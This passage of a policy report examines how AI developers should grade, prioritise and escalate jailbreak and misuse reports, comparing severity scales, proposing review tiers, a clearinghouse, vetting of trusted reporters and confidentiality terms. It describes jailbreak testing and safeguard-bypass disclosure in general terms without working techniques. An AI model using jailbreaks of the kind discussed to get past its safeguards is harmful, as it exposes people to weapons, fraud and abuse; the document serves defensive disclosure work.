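| Dangerous ability in a model with public weights | Nobody, for copies people already have; the developer, for the next release; hosts, for their own services | A safer release, and removal of modified copies from download sites | Tests of the new release and of hosted versions; none for private copies | Someone outside the company could still protect likely victims |

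## How should reports be graded and moved up a tier?

A developer that can't repair every jailbreak at once has to decide which to fix first. For nearly two decades, makers of ordinary software have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, to help set these priorities. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in July 2026. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, published a similar one. Public criteria also help reporters, because someone who thinks a grade is too low can point to the criterion the developer misapplied.

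### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models do the same | It produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
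| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

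A jailbreak can rate high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation, because the first concerns skill at hacking and the second concerns skill at using language models. For example, it might produce code that impresses a professional hacker but need an expert in prompting to operate it. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If only an expert can tell which answers work, the attacker still has to supply that expertise.

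The reviewer adds the four scores to get a level. Adding makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers behind them. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should pose almost no risk, however famous the technique is, and high scores on the other axes would still raise its total. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

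In other cases the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can use their judgement to raise but not to lower. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough on its own to need a response, a fix is unlikely soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another that hasn't been fixed.

### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in Log4j, free logging software that a vast number of programs use. The vulnerability became public in December 2021. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell before anyone else.

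Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the vulnerability at that time, so the capability gain is high. Breadth depends on what else the technique can do. If it finds only Log4Shell, breadth is zero, and the total may be too low for such an important discovery. The reviewer can then raise the level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find and critical vulnerability in widely used software as an example of an output that needs a response by itself.

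Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell. Every scanner already detects that vulnerability, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but attackers have much better tools today.

Grading reports against current tools is sensible, but the grades go out of date. A report that was serious when filed may look trivial a year later because other tools can now do the same thing. The developer should keep the original grade on file, or the reports it took longest to resolve will look as if they were never important.

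Developers could also use each other's models as an excuse not to fix a shared weakness. If the same jailbreak works on five companies' models, each company can truthfully say that attackers could get the same help from the other four. A reviewer deciding what attackers could already do should therefore exclude every model that the jailbreak affects.

The Amazon finding would probably be CJS-0 on this scale, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic proposed the scale within weeks of making that argument, so the scale unsurprisingly supports it. The argument is still good, but a government that accepted the scale could have asked to run the comparison itself, and the grade would have depended on the result.

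### Does the scale punish people who report privately?

Suppose two researchers find equally dangerous jailbreaks. One, whom Anthropic considers trusted, reports privately to the company, and the other posts the technique on X. The posted jailbreak gets the maximum score for discoverability and the private one gets zero, so the private report can end up at a lower level.

Grading a jailbreak higher once it has been published correctly reflects the current danger. Attackers can use the posted technique immediately, so a team that can repair only one jailbreak today should start with that one. But using the same grade to decide how long people wait rewards the wrong behaviour, because a researcher who is tired of waiting can raise the grade by publishing.

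The draft also contradicts itself about easy techniques. A technique that almost anyone could find gets full marks, but one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero, and an easy technique that a trusted researcher reports in confidence fits both descriptions. The higher score is safer, since the researcher's silence doesn't stop anyone else from finding the technique. The word "trusted" also has an odd effect. If the chemistry lecturer and a vetted testing firm reported the same hacking jailbreak in confidence, the lecturer's report could get the higher grade, because Anthropic has less reason to rely on a stranger's silence.

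A better rule would score how hard it would be for someone else to find the technique, whether or not the reporter has published it. Publication would then be a reason to speed up work on the report. The Frontier Model Forum's version is closer to this. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak gets zero for ease of discovery if finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and the top score if anyone can look it up.

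### Other scales

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework otherwise resembles Anthropic's draft. It scores four similar components from 0 to 3 and combines them into a rating from low to critical. It also sets a clearer standard for breadth, giving the top score only to jailbreaks that work in at least two unrelated categories of hacking without being redesigned. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

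CNAS proposed four axes in June. One of them, depth, has no direct counterpart in the two industry scales. It separates jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that last through a long conversation or a long task an AI agent carries out by itself. A jailbreak of an agent can do more damage because the agent acts on the answers.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that puts more weight on how widely a jailbreak works. Its formula is

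A reported jailbreak can be scored as 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects on which it works + 0.3 × fidelity of the answers).

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces answers with 80% fidelity, so it scores 6.95. With the same fidelity, the lecturer's jailbreak would score only 3.05 if it worked on one model from one vendor and on no other subject, even if the gas could kill a roomful of people. The score doesn't account for how much harm the answers could do. The formula would be more useful for deciding how many developers to warn.

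| Scale | What it scores | Result | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation, discoverability | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Hacking |
| Frontier Model Forum, as Tom's Hardware describes it | Capability gain, scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery | Low to critical | Hacking |
| CNAS | Universality, depth, danger of what it unlocks, diffusion | A judgement on each axis | Any dangerous field |
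| 0DIN | Vendors, models and subjects affected, fidelity | 0 to 10 | Several subjects |

### Biological weapons and abuse of individuals

The two industry scales are meant only for hacking, and developers would have to change them substantially before using them for biology. Anthropic's draft rates capability gain as high when a jailbreak helps experts as well as novices. But one of the main fears about biological weapons is that a model could guide someone with little training, and a jailbreak that did only that might score low. Scoring breadth is also a problem, because an attacker needs only one pathogen.

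The moving baseline also works differently in biology. Once scanners could detect Log4Shell, defenders could use them to find and patch their own systems, so the spread of the knowledge helped defenders as well as attackers. If several models will explain how to make a pathogen, attackers have more places to ask and nobody is better protected. On a biology scale, graders should be slower to treat such help as harmless just because it is available elsewhere.

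Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on grading for other catastrophic risks, and they name BioTIER as an existing standard a rubric could draw on. They also list SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, among the organisations whose proposals overlap with theirs.

Capability gain is nearly useless for grading reports of abuse against individuals. The man Jane Doe accuses of stalking her allegedly used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports, which he could have written without it. "Nudify" services existed before people used Grok to undress strangers. Both cases might score zero on a scale that stops when existing tools can do the same. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless and that companies should handle it through their ordinary policies. That advice is sound only if those policies include a way to grade the report.

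A rubric for misuse reports could ask who is in danger, how soon they could be hurt, whether the abuse is continuing, and whether the developer can stop it by closing an account. Doe's email would have received a high grade on all four. The bank analyst's report would also get a high grade, though perhaps a step lower, because the thefts threaten people's savings rather than their lives.

### Who should set the grade?

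The rule that judgement can only raise a level gives less protection than it appears to against a developer that wants a low grade, because the same developer chooses the four scores. Such a developer would be most tempted to be strict about capability gain, where a zero ends the scoring. A reporter who disputes a grade should therefore ask which tools or models the developer used for comparison and whether they really produced equivalent results.

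Under Anthropic's rule, an independent reviewer can still lower a mistaken grade. If the first reviewer overestimated the capability gain, the second should change that score, even though this lowers the total. The rule only prevents a reviewer from lowering the level while accepting the scores.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that people will doubt a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades, as they would doubt software makers who scored their own vulnerabilities. Its author prefers a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8. The author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in it, but the argument about credibility is right.

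If the scale moved to OWASP, OWASP would write the criteria, but someone would still have to apply them. CNAS would have the government do this by testing each jailbreak and its variants on models from across the industry. The government has no model to sell, but it may have other interests, particularly at the National Security Agency, which carries out its own hacking operations. The June dispute also showed that officials can act on a grade that the developer's tests don't support.

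### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal

The plan Barton-Cooper and Gleave published in August 2026 has two parts. Each developer could carry out the first now, but the second needs a new organisation.

In the first part of the plan, every developer would open a year-round public channel for reporting jailbreaks and publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a finding counts as severe. If a reporter disputed the grade, an independent expert would ideally assess the jailbreak against the same rubric. The developer could override the expert, but its leadership would have to sign off, and the override would appear in published totals. The plan also calls for narrower confidentiality agreements and regular sharing of jailbreak data between developers.

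AI companies already share some information with each other. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the Forum's member companies signed in March 2025. It lets them share details of jailbreaks, which recipients may use only for safety and security. The Forum reports concrete improvements in the first year but doesn't say how many. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reasonably ask for figures on how much the members share.

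The expert appeal is the most valuable of these measures because it addresses the developer's interest in a low grade. The published totals matter too. Without figures from the dispute body User Rights, for example, nobody could have known that TikTok follows its recommendations far more often than Meta does. The totals should come with the subject and both grades of each override, because three overrides could mean three harmless disagreements or three ignored reports of ways to make a nerve agent.

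The plan leaves open who chooses and pays the expert. A developer that picks its own experts could choose ones who seldom disagree with it. One option is a standing list that developers and researchers both approve, with the developer paying a fixed fee regardless of who wins. The list would be short in some fields, because few people can both judge a recipe for a weapon and be trusted with it.

The second part is a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would handle reports for all the developers.

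1. It would accept jailbreaks from researchers and ordinary users all year, after checking their identity.
2. It would grade them against one rubric, with help from outside specialists.
3. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that allows a reasonable period for repairs.
4. After the embargo it would help reporters publish, pay them from a fund that the developers finance, and release figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each model's repairs take.

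A central body for these reports would follow the example of CERT/CC, which has coordinated responses to software vulnerabilities since 1988. The lecturer would have a single place to send the jailbreak, and someone with no AI model of their own to defend would grade it.

The clearinghouse would also have drawbacks. It would hold many working jailbreaks in one place, which would make it a target for thieves and spies. It couldn't delete them after a repair, because someone has to test whether they still work on the next version of the model. Checking everyone's identity would deter a developer's own employees from reporting, since they might have good reasons to stay anonymous. The clearinghouse would also depend on money from the companies it grades, so a fixed levy would be safer than voluntary payments that a developer could stop after a bad year.

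The plan would do little for the analyst, because a clearinghouse can rerun a jailbreak but can't look up a fraudster's account. It also shouldn't send an accused person's name to every AI company. For misuse reports, the second review inside the developer is much more important than a clearinghouse.

### A ladder of tiers

Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately after it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. This is the most specific response it links to its severity scale, but it sets no deadline for confirming the severity and gives no timetable for the other levels.

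Events should be able to move a jailbreak report up a tier, whatever its first grade was. Experience in software security suggests that grades alone are not enough. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set federal agencies' repair deadlines, Resilient Cyber reports. The scores ignore whether attackers are using a vulnerability and whether the affected system is exposed to them. Companies that choose what to repair by the likelihood of an attack can cover the same risk with about an eighth of the work.

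The ladder below combines the existing channels with the proposals. The 15-day limit comes from the rule Anthropic will apply to other organisations from January 2027. The other deadlines are suggestions.

| Tier | What brings a report here | Who decides | By when | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First review | Any report | The developer's triage staff | Reply and first test within 48 hours, grade within 7 days | At some developers, for some reports |
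| 2. Second review | Silence after 7 days, a rejection, a disputed grade or a failed retest | A senior employee who took no part in the first decision | 7 days | No developer is known to offer outsiders a right to it |
| 3. Expert appeal | The reporter still disputes the grade | An independent expert, whom the developer's leadership can override on the record | 14 days | Proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
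| 4. Coordinator | The developer is silent for 15 days or won't act, or several developers are affected | The coordinator, on whom to tell and when to publish | Depends on the embargo | For software, yes; the AI clearinghouse is a proposal |
| 5. Government | A severe danger that the developer won't or can't contain | An agency with the staff to test the report | Depends on the danger | Some contacts exist; CNAS proposes a standing process |
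| Emergency route, from any tier | Someone is in danger, or attackers are using the jailbreak | A duty officer who can close accounts and restrict features | The same day | Partly: Anthropic and OpenAI have announced round-the-clock teams for jailbreaks |

The early deadlines require little of developers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a full investigation lead to hasty and unreliable conclusions. Within a week, a developer should be able to give a provisional grade and explain it, even if the repair takes much longer.

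If a retest shows that the fix failed, the report should go straight to the second tier, so that the person who closed it doesn't judge their own work. When a report is rejected as out of scope, the first reviewer may have applied the programme's rules correctly, so the senior employee who reviews it again should ask whether the problem is real and which team can fix it.

High grades should shorten these deadlines. A low grade shouldn't remove the right to a second review, because the reporter may be disputing the grade itself. To keep the number of second reviews manageable, a developer could allow one such review per report unless the reporter has new evidence.

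Reports of active harm need their own deadline. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of publishing after seven days when someone is already exploiting a vulnerability in another organisation's software, and may allow seven more if that organisation is working on a fix. Publishing a dangerous jailbreak after a week would often be reckless, but a week is a fair limit for putting a temporary measure in place, such as a cautious classifier. Reports that a person is in danger need a much faster response.

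Under this ladder, Doe's email would have gone to a duty officer the same day. The officer could have seen the earlier flag on the man's account and suspended the account while someone investigated. The man could have appealed if Doe was wrong. The lecturer's report would move more slowly. If the developer dismissed the jailbreak as too narrow, the lecturer could ask for a second review, and then for an independent chemist to judge whether the instructions would produce the gas, without having to publish anything.

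### More reports than reviewers

Escalation tiers work only if someone has time to read the reports. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between having a way to receive reports and being able to act on them. It recommends that organisations build up staff and procedures as they take on duties to report.

Suppose a developer receives 150 reports a week and can handle 100. Ten come from vetted reporters, and staff deal with those first. That leaves time for 90 of the 140 public reports, so the public backlog grows by 50 a week and reaches 500 after ten weeks. If staff take public reports in order of arrival, someone who writes in then will wait more than five weeks.

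If 40% of the vetted reports and 2% of the public ones are serious, vetted reporters send 4 serious reports a week and the public sends 2.8. The public reports then contain about 41% of the serious ones, even though reading each of them hardly seems worthwhile.

Taking vetted reports first still helps, because the staff then miss one serious report a week, compared with about 2.3 if they picked 100 of the 150 reports at random. But the missed report always comes from the public, so a developer that judged its system by how satisfied its vetted reporters were would never notice it.

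A quick first check could find most of the remaining serious reports. Suppose the check takes a tenth as long as a full review, and that it flags 90% of the serious public reports and, by mistake, 20% of the others. Checking all 140 public reports would then take as long as 14 full reviews, and the check would flag about 30 reports. After reviewing the vetted and flagged reports, the staff would have time for 46 of the other 110.

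| | Chosen at random | Vetted reports first | Vetted first, plus a quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews a week | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Reports left without a full review | 50 | 50 | 64 |
| Serious reports among them | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The quick check leaves more reports unreviewed but far fewer serious ones, about one every six weeks. This result depends on the check's accuracy. A short public rubric would improve that accuracy because reporters would know which facts to put first, though people who want attention would also learn what to exaggerate.

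Second reviews also take staff time. Suppose one in five people whose report gets a full review asks for a second one, which takes twice as long. If the same staff did both, they could complete only about 71 first reviews a week instead of 100, and the backlog would grow by 79 a week instead of 50. A developer that offers appeals without hiring staff to handle them would therefore leave more reports unanswered, which leads people to escalate.

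## Who should get a privileged channel, and on what terms?

A developer that can't read every report will catch more of the serious ones if it starts with those from vetted reporters, but other people's reports are then less likely to be read. A lot depends on who is vetted, who vets them and what they receive in return.

No AI developer appears to run a trusted-flagger programme that lets charities and other civil society groups report problems with its models. Meta and Google have such programmes, but for posts and videos on their social media platforms. Among outsiders, AI developers give special treatment mostly to bounty participants, hired testers and government institutes.

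### What privilege can consist of

| Privilege | What the reporter gains | Closest existing example | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named contact | The report reaches someone who can act on it | The testing group FAR.AI's contacts at several developers | Vetted reporters |
| A deadline for reply | The reporter knows when to escalate | Anthropic's three business days for security reports | Everyone, with a shorter deadline for vetted reporters |
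| A protected account | Testing doesn't lead to a ban | Anthropic's free test access for its biology bounty | Vetted people who test safeguards |
| Reasons for a decision | The reporter can correct a mistake or add evidence | OpenAI's explanations to security researchers | Everyone |
| An appeal | Someone new looks at the report | None known for jailbreaks | Everyone |

Explaining decisions and hearing appeals takes staff time, but a developer can do both for strangers with little risk, as long as it doesn't reveal how its classifiers work. OpenAI promises researchers a detailed explanation when it downgrades a report they submitted to its security bounty. The chemistry lecturer wouldn't get one, because that bounty excludes jailbreaks.

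A protected account is riskier because its holder can ask about pathogens or malware repeatedly without losing access, so the developer needs to know that the holder is a researcher. Named contacts have to be scarce because a contact shared by thousands of people is no better than a general inbox. Even a good contact guarantees little, as Adam Gleave of FAR.AI has found.

### Who gets special treatment now

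In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Biologists no longer have to wait for the next campaign. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. OpenAI has also sent invitations to its own "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers", who test safeguards by attacking them.

These participants have privileges for one narrow task. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), they had to find a single prompt that got answers to all five of the company's biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. A participant who found a way to get ransomware from the model would have had no special route for reporting it.

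Hired testers usually see a model earlier and know whom to contact. Longpre and Appel place them between a developer's own staff and independent researchers, who have no contract with the developer. The developer picks its testers and can decline to hire them again, which gives testers a reason to be tactful about bad results.

Government institutes need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, but not its money. Quartz (2026) reported that, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised "designated government partners" more early access to future models.

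On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that from January 2027 vetted researchers, whom OpenAI doesn't choose, will be able to request data for studying systemic risks and judging whether OpenAI's countermeasures are adequate. Other researchers will have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Neither right obliges OpenAI to answer a jailbreak report. The designation also doesn't give trusted flaggers a role, because the DSA's rule on them applies to online platforms and not to search engines.

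### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

People who test safeguards often break the developer's terms of service, which forbid the answers they are trying to get. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted pictures. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees. The researchers withheld most other cases to protect people's anonymity, and they acknowledge that their discussions with colleagues left out anyone the rules had already scared away. Their evidence therefore shows that suspensions happened, but not how often.

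The researchers asked developers for two promises. One is a legal safe harbour, which would rule out lawsuits over good-faith research. In the United States, such lawsuits would most likely rely on laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing copyright protections. They insist that the company shouldn't have sole discretion over what counts as good faith. A court could judge that afterwards from what the researcher did.

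A technical safe harbour would protect accounts. This is harder, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell them apart:

- Universities, non-profits or a public research programme could vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse traced to them. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.
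- The developer could review suspensions afterwards, preferably with independent help. It would publish its criteria, reply by a deadline, give reasons and restore the accounts of researchers it had wrongly penalised.

Vetting by universities would suit the lecturer, whose employer already knows their identity and work, much better than a self-taught jailbreaker. A university that is held responsible for misuse has little reason to vouch for a stranger. The proposal includes non-profits partly to widen access, but it acknowledges that a developer could still choose only a few convenient partners. More people can use an appeal, but only after losing their accounts.

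Developers have adopted more of the proposal's legal half. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft. By November 2025 it promised the same protection in its security bounty terms for research on "model issues", even though jailbreaks couldn't earn a reward there. Anthropic has moved less. In its May 2026 security bounty policy, it generally presumes that people who follow the rules are acting in good faith, but it keeps the final decision for itself.

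HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise to waive some of their terms of service, not to sue, and to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work. HackerOne didn't name any AI developer as an adopter when it announced the standard. In its older standard for security research, HackerOne tells companies and researchers who disagree about whether research was done in good faith to look to common research practice. That is fairer than letting the company decide alone, but someone still has to judge whether the research followed common practice.

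No developer appears to have delegated the vetting of safety researchers to universities or non-profits. This leaves a gap, because most researchers are more likely to have their accounts suspended than to be sued.

### Child-safety organisations

A hotline that keeps finding sexual images of children made with the same image generator would be an obvious candidate for a privileged channel. But it can't prove the flaw in the usual way, by repeating the request and attaching the result. Longpre and colleagues point out that in some countries, knowingly asking a model for such an image can be a crime, even to test it. A developer's safe harbour can't stop a prosecution because it covers only civil claims. Longpre and colleagues want governments to publish clear rules for this kind of testing and, where appropriate, to protect testers by statute.

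Until then, a channel for these organisations needs different terms. Anthropic asks people who email it about jailbreaks for enough detail to replicate the problem. A hotline should only have to send a written description, along with an account name, the image's location or its digital fingerprint where the law allows. The developer can search its own records for the rest. The same criminal law may apply to the developer's staff when they try to reproduce the flaw, so they need legal advice before the first such report arrives.

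Child-safety groups already work with AI companies in other ways. Thorn, a non-profit, publishes progress reports on safety commitments by companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Tech Coalition has written a framework to help model developers report on their work against child sexual exploitation, including how to interpret the results of safety tests. Both make companies more accountable, but a hotline with an urgent finding also needs a contact at the company.

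### How to vet reporters, and when to drop them

The checks on a reporter should match the privilege they want. A bank that wants a faster way to report fraud has to prove its identity and name an employee responsible for its reports, but it doesn't need to know anything about jailbreaks. Someone who wants a protected account should also have to prove their identity, but a university or non-profit could hold that information and give the developer only a reference number. Other reports could stay anonymous, as Longpre and Appel recommend.

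Expertise is harder to check. Affiliation and experience are easy to ask about, but they may be poor predictors of who can break a safeguard. In an earlier Anthropic challenge, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Only four teams won a reward. A developer that had chosen a few dozen people by their CVs could easily have missed some of the winners. A practical test would be fairer. The developer could train a model to keep a harmless secret and admit applicants who extract it.

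A record of accuracy helps the developer judge regular reporters, but it takes a long time to build. If 8 of someone's first 10 reports are valid, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The developer also decides which reports are valid, so a strict accuracy threshold would let it remove people who keep disagreeing with it. Careless or invented evidence should count against a reporter, but penalizing disputes over severity would lead members to send only the findings they expect the developer to like.

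Independence also matters. Bounty participants are paid for finding problems, which encourages them to report. A firm that gets most of its income from one developer is less independent, and should disclose that. It could still have a fast channel for its own findings, but it shouldn't vet other researchers or hear their appeals.

A reporter should lose their status for leaking a working method, using a test account to do harm, or repeatedly sending careless reports. They shouldn't lose it for criticising the developer or warning another company whose model has the same flaw. If a test account looks dangerous, the developer should suspend it immediately. But whoever vetted the reporter should make the final decision on their status, after hearing the reporter's side, much as EU regulators do with trusted flaggers.

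### Confidentiality agreements

Privileged access to an AI developer usually comes with a confidentiality agreement, and for good reason. A method that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous for as long as it works, and a contract is harder to ignore than a courtesy embargo. An agreement also lets the developer share more with testers. Anthropic, for example, could hardly hand out its harmful biology questions without some promise of secrecy.

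The actual terms go further than this reason requires, at least for biology.

| Programme | What stays secret | When the researcher may publish | Warning other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology jailbreaks | All jailbreaks, including resolved ones, plus the questions, details of the safeguards and models, and other participants' names | Only with Anthropic's express consent | No clear permission |
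| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks | All prompts, answers, findings and communications | No date in the disclosure terms | No clear permission |
| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 | No confidentiality agreement | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Allowed |
| Anthropic, ordinary security flaws | The flaw, until Anthropic confirms in writing | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Allowed for similar flaws in their services |
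| OpenAI, ordinary security flaws | The flaw, until OpenAI authorises release | OpenAI aims to authorise release within 90 days | Not stated |

Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, while Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the biology terms may also stop a researcher from warning a government. Security researchers traditionally accepted an embargo of a few months and could tell affected parties privately in the meantime. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign away their right to speak to tell a company about its own faults, perhaps without pay. Users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants in OpenAI's biology bounty have no recourse if the company rejects a submission. Forum comments don't show how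 many good researchers stay away, but the complaint is sound, because a finding stays confidential even if OpenAI rejects it.

OpenAI and Anthropic give themselves more freedom to publish when they find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's policy for those reports says it may publish if the other company hasn't acted diligently, or if the two materially disagree about severity or repairs. Under Anthropic's policy, it aims to share details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or sooner if a patch comes out. Unlike a software flaw, a method for making a pathogen can't be patched, so bounty participants shouldn't have the same right to publish one, but they should be allowed to take it to someone else who can keep it secret.

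The best argument for Anthropic's rule on resolved jailbreaks is that a variation may still work, or the same jailbreak may work on another company's model. But that possibility only justifies keeping the exact method secret, and it makes warning the other company more urgent.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's alternative is sensible. The agreement would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers. One more exception would let a researcher whose report was rejected take the full finding to an independent expert or coordinator bound by the same duty of secrecy.

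A harsh agreement can also make leaks more likely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many jailbreakers already post their findings on X. Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher without a legitimate, well-paid channel may sell their findings to criminals.

### A simulation of whose reports get attention

Privileged channels could also change who reports. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) explores this with a computer simulation of an overloaded supervisor, which could be a regulator or a company's own board.

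Each month the supervisor receives an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing events and 5 from experts. It has enough staff time for about half the work. Every report has a cost in staff time, a score from 0 to 1 for how easily someone could run into or exploit the problem (its accessibility), and a figure for potential damage. The last two give its priority:

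priority = log(1 + accessibility × potential damage)

A user's report with accessibility 0.7 and damage 100 scores about 4.3, while an expert's with accessibility 0.3 and damage 500 scores about 5.0. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 15 months for each of four policies. The damage figures below have no real-world unit and are useful only for comparison.

| Policy | How the supervisor chooses | Average potential damage of the reports it handles |
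|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | In order of arrival | 181 |
| Random | By lot | 205 |
| Priority | The set with the highest total priority that staff have time for | 559 |
| Diversity | As above, with extra weight for covering different kinds of risk | 458 |

When reports were chosen by priority, the average report handled had roughly three times as much damage at stake. This also shifted attention from ordinary users towards experts and testing events, although the sender is not a factor in the policy. The shift was slight in the one run described in detail.

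They then let reporters react. Members of a group became keener to report when the supervisor handled more of their reports than they expected, and less keen when it handled fewer. Over time, experts' incentive to report rose while the other two groups' fell. Security and alignment problems became rarer, but problems with content moderation and user experience came back.

Much of this follows from the simulation's inputs. With the distributions that Cebrian and colleagues chose, an expert's report involves on average at least ten times as much damage as an ordinary user's. It also takes about five times as much staff time, so handling one can displace about five reports from users. The simulated experts never report privacy problems, misinformation or bias, so any shift towards experts takes attention away from those subjects. The researchers also assumed that ignored reporters lose interest,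 which is plausible, but the simulation isn't evidence for it.

They tested the first-come and priority policies on about 152,000 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic language, using software that rates toxicity to estimate the damage. The test is inconclusive because the conversations weren't reports and had no expert or public reporters, so it couldn't show whether attention shifts between the two groups. The toxicity ratings would also miss the bank's fraudster, whose letters are polite.

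The simulation is most useful as a warning that the public can lose out even when staff score every report by the same rules. A privileged channel would add to that disadvantage. A remedy might mean that staff handle less serious reports, since the average report handled under the diversity policy involved about a fifth less damage than under the priority policy. A developer could test whether the simulated feedback happens in practice by checking whether people who got no answer ever report again.

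### Different terms for different reporters

The best argument for giving a privileged channel to people who report misuse is speed, because a bank or charity may know about a danger days before the developer does. For people who report jailbreaks, the stronger argument is accuracy, because a good tester sends evidence that staff can reproduce. The two groups should therefore get different terms.

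| Reporter | What the channel should offer | What to check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or other fraud target | A contact who can trace and close accounts | Identity and a responsible employee | It accuses an innocent customer |
| Victim-support charity | The same, with a reply the same day | Identity and experience with such cases | An abuser uses the charity to silence a victim |
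| Child-safety hotline | A contact trained to handle illegal material | Legal authority for its work | It breaks the law by sending evidence |
| Jailbreak researcher | A protected account and a confidentiality agreement with exceptions | Identity and a practical test | The method leaks |
| Anyone with a single report | A reply, reasons and a second review | Only the report | Staff never get to it |

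Developers should have the least say over who gets a privileged channel when they would benefit most from choosing a friendly reporter. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helps people get into its access programmes. This is only an impression, from 2024, but a developer could address the concern by publishing how many people apply, how many it accepts and why it rejects the rest. It should also publish response times for members alongside those for the public. If members get an answer in a day and everyone else waits two months, the developer should move staff to the public queue before it admits more members.

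Jane Doe wouldn't have qualified for any kind of membership, and she shouldn't have needed to. Victims usually have one report to make, no record of accuracy and an obvious personal interest in the result, so they would do badly on almost every test that makes sense for regular reporters. A charity could have helped her organize the evidence and passed it to a named contact, but her email had already given OpenAI enough information to look up the man's account that day.

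## What can an outside coordinator do when the developer does not act?

An outside coordinator can find someone at the company who will answer, confirm that the flaw is real, warn other companies that share it, and set a date for going public, but it can't order the developer to fix anything. These steps may be enough for the chemistry lecturer, whose report the developer has ignored or dismissed, but they are less useful to the bank's analyst, who needs an account closed.

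CERT/CC has handled jailbreaks as well as ordinary software flaws. The researcher Dave Kuszmar took part in two of the jailbreak cases, one of which may still be open.

### How CERT/CC handles a case

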